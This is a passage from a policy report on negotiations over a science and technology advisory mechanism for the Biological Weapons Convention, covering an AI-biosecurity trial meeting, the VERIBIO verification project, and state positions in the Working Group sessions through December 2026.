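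The subject was AI's effect on biosecurity and international cooperation. Jeremias spoke first, explaining the BWC's norms and the open questions that AI raised for biosecurity, verification and tracing the source of an attack. He also described gaps in the understanding of what AI tools could do and pointed out that few countries regulated them. He considered new EU rules and a US executive order unspecific. He added that a scientific advisory body could strengthen the confidence-building measures.

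Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria then described South African uses of AI to monitor pests and manage disease. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham spoke about the abilities and limits of chatbots, biological design tools and automated laboratories. After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups that answered the same four questions. The table gives some of their answers.

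| AI's effect on | How could it help? | How could it harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and international cooperation | Develop medicines and vaccines; share information with countries that have fewer resources | Hide illicit work; widen the gap between countries; spread distrust through disinformation |
| Security under the BWC | Track outbreaks; summarise confidence-building declarations; spot suspicious purchases | Help create agents that are hard to detect; expose weak points in health systems; distract from older threats |

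Participants gave conflicting answers about AI, saying that it could narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries but also that it could widen it. The InterAcademy Partnership explains that the hopeful answer came from a discussion of access to the tools, which left out the money and expertise needed to run them. Participants also said that monitoring for suspicious purchases would probably not reveal intent and that someone would have to ask further questions. The Hamburg group had found the same limit with its trade data.

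Participants agreed most clearly that AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant to the Convention. They suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists study it. They also proposed writing a primer on AI for member states and making the subject a regular item on an advisory body's agenda. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and participants worried that attention to AI could draw resources away from more probable threats.

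Some of the group's technical findings soon became outdated. The group listed AI's inability to reason its way to research questions and hypotheses as a limitation, though it expected that this limitation might weaken with time. It had weakened by late 2026, when AI systems were planning experiments and drawing conclusions from the results. An advisory body reporting on AI every five years would have been badly out of date for most of that period.

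Forman drafted the report overnight, and the participants revised it during the meeting. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month for this work. The participants accepted a preliminary version as an accurate record and made later changes by correspondence. They did not try to write recommendations.

In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024), the organisers called the exercise "compelling evidence" that a hybrid body was feasible and beneficial. They argued that both parts were useful because the larger meeting identified and refined topics and the smaller one examined them closely. Their technical report gives weaker support for this. It records that the small groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues as the online meeting, and that the four questions they received were still very broad.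 The participants wanted another group of specialists for detailed work on protein design.

The trial showed that scientists from many countries, including Iran and the United States, could discuss a sensitive subject and agree on a common record within two days. It could not show that governments would let them do so under the treaty, because the organisers chose the topic and the experts. Even the "open-ended" meeting was by invitation, so no state could send a delegate with instructions or block a participant. Participants also did not have to agree on recommendations, which would have been the part of the job most likely to divide them. The Trieste group had 38 invited participants, almost twice as many as the 20-member committee in UNIDIR's hybrid design.

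The organisers urged states to settle the criteria for choosing members and the method for choosing topics at the outset, and to decide how to keep sensitive discussions confidential without making the whole process secret. They also found from experience that much depends on routine support, such as obtaining visas for experts.

### VERIBIO and the German parliament's study

The group's technical work has returned to verification. Since October 2024 Jeremias has led VERIBIO, a project for the German research ministry on how states might preventively verify compliance with the BWC. Engineers and bioinformaticians are trying to show that a method can work for products made with bacteria, while social scientists study how it could fit into an arms control agreement. In an account of an event held alongside the Working Group's August 2026 session, UNIDIR (2026) described the project as early-stage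 research by the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg.

VERIBIO's researchers use an AI model to detect anomalies. Each bacterial strain has a "fingerprint", and a deviation from it could indicate that someone has replaced the expected strain with one that produces a harmful agent. The researchers want to detect such changes without exposing confidential details of the manufacturing process. If they succeed, they would answer part of Mahley's 2001 case against the protocol.

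A deviation would still need an explanation, since it might come from contamination or a legitimate change to the strain or process. Too many false alarms would make the system useless to inspectors. The method also depends on a trustworthy record of normal production, because a plant that had made a harmful agent from the beginning could present that as normal. Even with a reliable detector, states would have to agree on who could install it and see the results, which the BWC does not currently provide for.

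Since October 2024, Jeremias has also consulted on a report for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, which advises members of parliament on new technologies. The University of Hamburg lists him as a consultant for the report, which covers biotechnology and AI, and the risks that research in these fields poses for security and the proliferation of biological weapons.

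## Negotiating the mechanism, 2023 to December 2026

Member states had 60 working days over four years to turn the 2022 decision into a design they could all accept. By August 2026 they had agreed on most of the text for a hybrid body, but not on how easily a single state could stop it from working.

### From one sentence to a draft

The Working Group first debated science and technology in August 2023, at its second session. Among the papers on a mechanism, delegates most often mentioned those from Britain, Russia and Iran, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Delegates from Panama, Uganda and South Korea then drafted papers between sessions as "Friends of the Chair". By 2025 most delegates who stated a preference accepted a hybrid, because it contained what they wanted even if it also contained things they did not.

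In 2024 many states wanted to adopt the S&T mechanism and the cooperation mechanism at a Special Conference the following year, before the group finished the rest of its work. Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who had become chair that August, issued a draft decision on 8 December. Russia halted the plan on the penultimate evening of the session by reading the group's mandate in a way that the plan's supporters did not share. The mandate provides for a report "at the completion of its work", which leaves room to argue that states could not adopt two items early. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own reading in a joint paper, but a Special Conference would also have needed consensus.

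On 28 July 2025 Meyer sent out a "rolling text", a working draft for delegates to comment on. Its science section covered codes of conduct, research guidelines and foresight, but left out both mechanisms, which Meyer was handling separately. Russia submitted a paper on the principles of each mechanism to the August session.

That summer the International Science Council (2025) also called for a dedicated advisory mechanism. Its expert group pointed out that the Convention had relied on ad hoc panels and occasional papers from national delegations. The group wanted timely advice to reach every member state, whatever its scientific resources. Governments with their own biosecurity laboratories can already find out what a new technique means for the treaty, but many members have none.

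On 1 October, Meyer put everything into one document, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Its preamble gives the S&T mechanism an advisory role and no authority over policy. The criteria for choosing the mechanism's committee (qualifications, publications, international experience) are close to those Russia proposed in 2016, so Russia's objections were probably not to having a science committee.

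CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes how the seventh session, in December 2025, ended without a final report. The group missed its target of finishing that year, and Meyer called another session for February 2026, using days set aside for August.

Drafts were now colour-coded, with green for text that states had accepted in a formal meeting and yellow for text they had accepted only in informal talks. The share of text in green or yellow rose from about 60 per cent at the start of the February session (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026) to 93.5 per cent by the end of August (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). These percentages overstate the progress because they measure the amount of text, so a dispute over the words "by consensus" hardly affects them. Green text is also provisional, and if states do not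 adopt the whole report, none has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted.

### The parts of the mechanism

The October 2025 draft set out the whole mechanism, and states amended it during 2026. On 27 August, the Implementation Support Unit circulated Rev.7, which included all the August changes. The table shows the October design with the main changes.

| Part | Members | Who chooses them | Task | Reports to |
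|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state that wishes to take part | Each state | A broad review of the year's topics, in a four-day meeting | The Reporting Committee and, every year, all member states |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts | States nominate; the Review Conference appoints | Findings and recommendations, in two three-day meetings a year | Member states, through the Review Group |
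| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 specialists, including outsiders | The working group's chair proposes names; states may object | One technical question, for a limited time | The two standing bodies, then member states |
| Bureau | A chair and two vice-chairs | The Review Group, every year, from its own members | Leading the mechanism and chairing its meetings | Member states, in an annual summary |

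Governments would nominate the experts, but all of them would serve as individuals. Under the October draft, their terms would last three years and be renewable once. Some of the first members, chosen by lot, would have two-year terms so that they do not all leave together, which would avoid the problem the OPCW board had in 2009.

The Review Group's meetings are closed, but every state has a place in the discussion because a state without an expert there could send an observer. In February Australia objected to a draft rule that all observers must be citizens of BWC member states. Observers from the World Health Organization represent that body, so Australia saw no reason for the rules to restrict their nationality.

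The Reporting Committee would be mainly responsible for turning science into advice. In February states agreed to pay its members' costs from their regular contributions, so a scientist from a poor country could serve without waiting for a donor. States also increasingly favoured a procedure in which the mechanism's chair draws up a list from the nominations and the Review Conference adopts it as a whole. This discourages bargaining over individual names, but because adoption requires consensus, a state that objects to one scientist could hold up all 25.

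On 21 August states accepted the paragraphs on the committee's composition, apart from the words "by consensus". They also agreed that the Review Conference would approve a list of replacements in advance and that states would fill a vacancy by meeting informally, perhaps online, to pick one. A United Nations transcript of that day's morning meeting shows that Russia and the United States understood the list differently. The US delegation assumed that replacements, like the original members, would come from the Review Group. Russia said that they could be other experts. The United States withdrew its amendment but said it would have to look at the related text again.

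The October draft would have let the annual Meeting of States Parties appoint the bureau. By August 2026 the draft let the Review Group appoint it instead, so this decision was no longer part of the dispute over what the annual meeting may do. Two phrases in that paragraph of the draft remained in brackets, one of them about consensus.

UNIDIR's 2021 estimates assumed the mechanism would need one new post in the Implementation Support Unit, whereas the October draft provided for three. In February 2026 states accepted a paragraph on enlarging the unit but left the numbers blank.

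### How a topic would reach states

Meyer opened the August 2026 session by mentioning recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Delegates could learn more that week only at side events. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) listed one such event, a 45-minute briefing by speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Johns Hopkins.

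AI-designed viruses could become a topic under the mechanism if the Review Conference chose a broad theme such as AI and biology, or if states approved an additional topic between conferences. The Review Group would then meet, normally within 90 days of the annual meeting or the Review Conference. Its experts might spend their four days on what the design tools can do, what laboratory skills users still need and how the same tools could help medicine.

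The Reporting Committee would take over the group's review and work out the consequences for the treaty. It might recommend, for example, that states tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If it lacked the specialists it needed, it could ask for a temporary working group of virologists and AI researchers. Under the October draft, the working group starts only if no state objects in writing and enough money is available. Its members would get 60 days' notice of a meeting, unless they agreed to meet sooner.

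The committee's report would then go through the Review Group to all member states, who would decide whether to act. Germany pointed out in August that if the committee meets after the Review Group, the group may not be able to consider the report in time. Unless the group considered it online, a report finished in the autumn could wait until the next year's meeting. Even so, a topic approved in December could lead to a report in one or two years, whereas under the old system a new technique could wait four years to get onto an agenda.

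### The compromise on annual reports

States settled whether the committee would report annually only in August 2026. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, records the main argument, on 18 August. Russia wanted the committee's reports to go to the Review Conference, because Article XII of the treaty gives that conference the task of reviewing new science. Cuba also opposed reporting to the annual meeting. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama, Singapore, Germany and South Korea also wanted yearly reporting, and the United States proposed sending the reports to the Meeting of States Parties.

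Iran was more concerned about how the committee's output would reach the Review Conference. It wanted everything to go first through the Review Group, where every state can have an expert.

The next day a small group led by Pakistan found a solution. The Review Group will report to states every year, and the Review Conference will receive a compilation covering five years. Under the new wording, reports will also go "through the Review Group", as Iran had wanted. States then agreed to limit temporary working groups to a specified time.

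The compromise works partly because it is vague. When the US delegate proposed naming the Meeting of States Parties as the recipient of the reports, Meyer suggested writing just "States Parties". Governments will therefore receive the reports every year, but states have not settled whether any meeting may act on them before the next Review Conference.

### What stayed open

For most of the August session, Meyer kept consensus and the role of the annual meeting out of the formal debate because states disagreed so much about them.

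Supporters of consensus regard it as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while critics say it gives each state a veto. Critics also argue that, in a scientific body, deciding what the evidence shows is different from making a political decision, and Meyer accepted this argument. Many who want consensus reports would let them record disagreements, and the October draft provided for reports "adopted by consensus, including different and any minority views". That protects an expert with an unpopular opinion, but the same expert could still block the report by refusing to adopt it.

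States have agreed that each Review Conference will decide whether to renew the mechanism, but here too they still disagree over the words "by consensus". If renewal requires consensus, one state could end the mechanism after five years without finding any fault in its work.

Russia used the unfinished text as leverage. On 18 August it would not confirm several paragraphs on the S&T mechanism until others confirmed a paragraph elsewhere in the report. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan presented new wording for a paragraph on the mechanism that its small group had almost settled. Russia said the whole paragraph was linked to consensus, and Meyer's older text went back into the draft.

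States disagree over whether the annual meeting can take decisions between Review Conferences. Some hold that only a Review Conference can take them. Others reply that a Review Conference can delegate its powers, as it did after the 2016 conference failed, when the next annual meeting adopted the work programme. They fear that if a Review Conference fails to appoint a committee or choose a theme, the mechanism will be unable to work for five years. Delegation would help but would not guarantee a decision, since the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 could not even hold substantive discussions.

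States divided along different lines over regional and gender balance. Niger wanted the choice of experts to achieve "equitable geographical representation", because the earlier wording required only best efforts. African, Latin American and Asian delegations supported this, as did Iran. Uganda's delegate said the country had many outbreaks and it would be shocking to discuss them without Ugandan experts. Panama argued that Latin America, Africa and Europe are vulnerable in different ways. The United States wanted to delete the references to both geography and gender. On 18 August it was the only state that refused to join a consensus on them, and it did not explain why in that meeting.

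On gender, Iran preferred "equal opportunities for participation of men and women" to "gender balance", and Russia agreed. Spain answered that it had already made a concession by accepting "gender balance". The Convention's regional groups date from the Cold War, and Russia has declared itself a "Group of One", which would complicate any geographical quota based on the groups.

The most detailed arguments were about conflicts of interest. Under the draft, each member of the committee and the working groups would be asked to declare anything that might affect their impartiality. Meyer wondered what would happen if a scientist did not declare shares in a biotechnology company, and whether the scientist or the government would be blamed. Cuba said nobody could verify the declarations. Russia thought them unnecessary because the nominating state was responsible for its expert, and feared that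 groundless accusations could block the experts' work.

Canada, Germany, Australia and France defended the declarations of interest as ordinary scientific practice that would build trust even without penalties. The United States agreed, adding that a declared interest need not disqualify anyone and that the most useful experts often have one. Britain suggested that the chair could review the membership of anyone who made a false declaration. India proposed making the declarations voluntary, but Panama thought this would undermine the mechanism.

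Both sides cited experience under the chemical weapons treaty. India said that this experience had raised concerns about politicisation. Poland's delegate said that the OPCW board had stricter rules, which let members report a colleague's conflict, and that the delegate had never seen a state misuse them. Poland's example is better evidence because it concerns a working board with a similar rule, although one delegate may not know of every case. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, thinks that people take declarations seriously because a scientist's reputation and future funding are at risk. If so, the missing penalty that Meyer noted matters less than it seems. States did not resolve the issue in August.

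### The link to the cooperation mechanism

Even complete agreement on science would not be enough to create the S&T mechanism because, CBW Events reports, states are unlikely to adopt either it or the cooperation mechanism without the other. Many developing countries accept controls on the misuse of biology partly in return for help with its peaceful uses under Article X. Each side also knows that it would lose leverage if the other side's preferred mechanism were adopted first.

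The October draft gave the cooperation mechanism an Advisory Group of all member states, a Steering Group of 20 states and a voluntary fund for projects such as laboratory training. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that its design matches that of the S&T mechanism. However, the Steering Group consists of governments, while the S&T mechanism's Reporting Committee is supposed to consist of independent scientists. The Steering Group would also work with the S&T mechanism to identify discoveries that could lead to new cooperation.

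In August the hardest disputes on this side were over money and sanctions. The United States opposed letting the fund accept money from donors other than member states, while every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the European Union could not. Canada and South Africa led talks on the fund and the Steering Group, which ended without agreement.

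Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted a paragraph on national trade rules to mention Article X by name. The United States, France, Germany and Japan preferred to mention only the Convention as a whole, so that the duty to share technology would not seem to outrank the duty to keep it from weapons makers. India and Norway got states to accept a paragraph recalling earlier understandings about restrictions on transfers, but part of it remained open. In another United Nations transcript from the session, India reported "deeply held views" and suggested using the Advisory Group to build trust over Article X.

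Guthrie identified Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Russian and Iranian ministers met a week before the August session and promised closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC. But the United States was also alone in its position on the fund and on regional and gender balance, so concessions from Russia and Iran would not resolve every dispute.

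The Hamburg group had no part in these bargains, which only states can make. UNODA listed Jeremias as a speaker at two side events that week. The United States and Germany organised the first, on AI tools for implementing the Convention. The second was on technical tools for prevention and risk assessment.

### The tenth session and the 2027 Review Conference

The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and runs until 11 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that biological weapons "could bring a catastrophe from which the world might never recover". He complained that the Convention still lacked a permanent science body, a cooperation mechanism and verification, according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In late November, Khotcholava had argued in *Strengthening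 the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as those from AI. A theme limited to AI would therefore be too narrow for the mechanism. On the opening day, the states had not yet adopted a final report.

If they do adopt one, the mechanism will still need approval from the Tenth Review Conference in 2027, again by consensus, because the group can only make recommendations. States are due to set the conference's dates at their annual meeting of 14 to 16 December. They also need a way to start the mechanism. Guthrie pointed out in February that the procedure then gaining support required the chair to prepare the list of committee members before a Review Conference, but there could be no chair until a Review Conference had created the mechanism. Meyer warned in August that without arrangements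 for immediate action, some decisions might have to wait for the following Review Conference in 2032.

Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, said on his last working day in Geneva, in August, that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said states would return to where they stood in 2021 because they would not repeat the work of the past four years.

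Guthrie finds it hard to see what the 2027 conference could then achieve, since many states would not want to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing. Some individual delegates have begun to talk about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty has no equivalent of Article X, so states could set up scientific advice under it without balancing it against a cooperation mechanism. But the Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, and Guthrie thinks the advice would mainly be limited to helping investigators examine alleged attacks.
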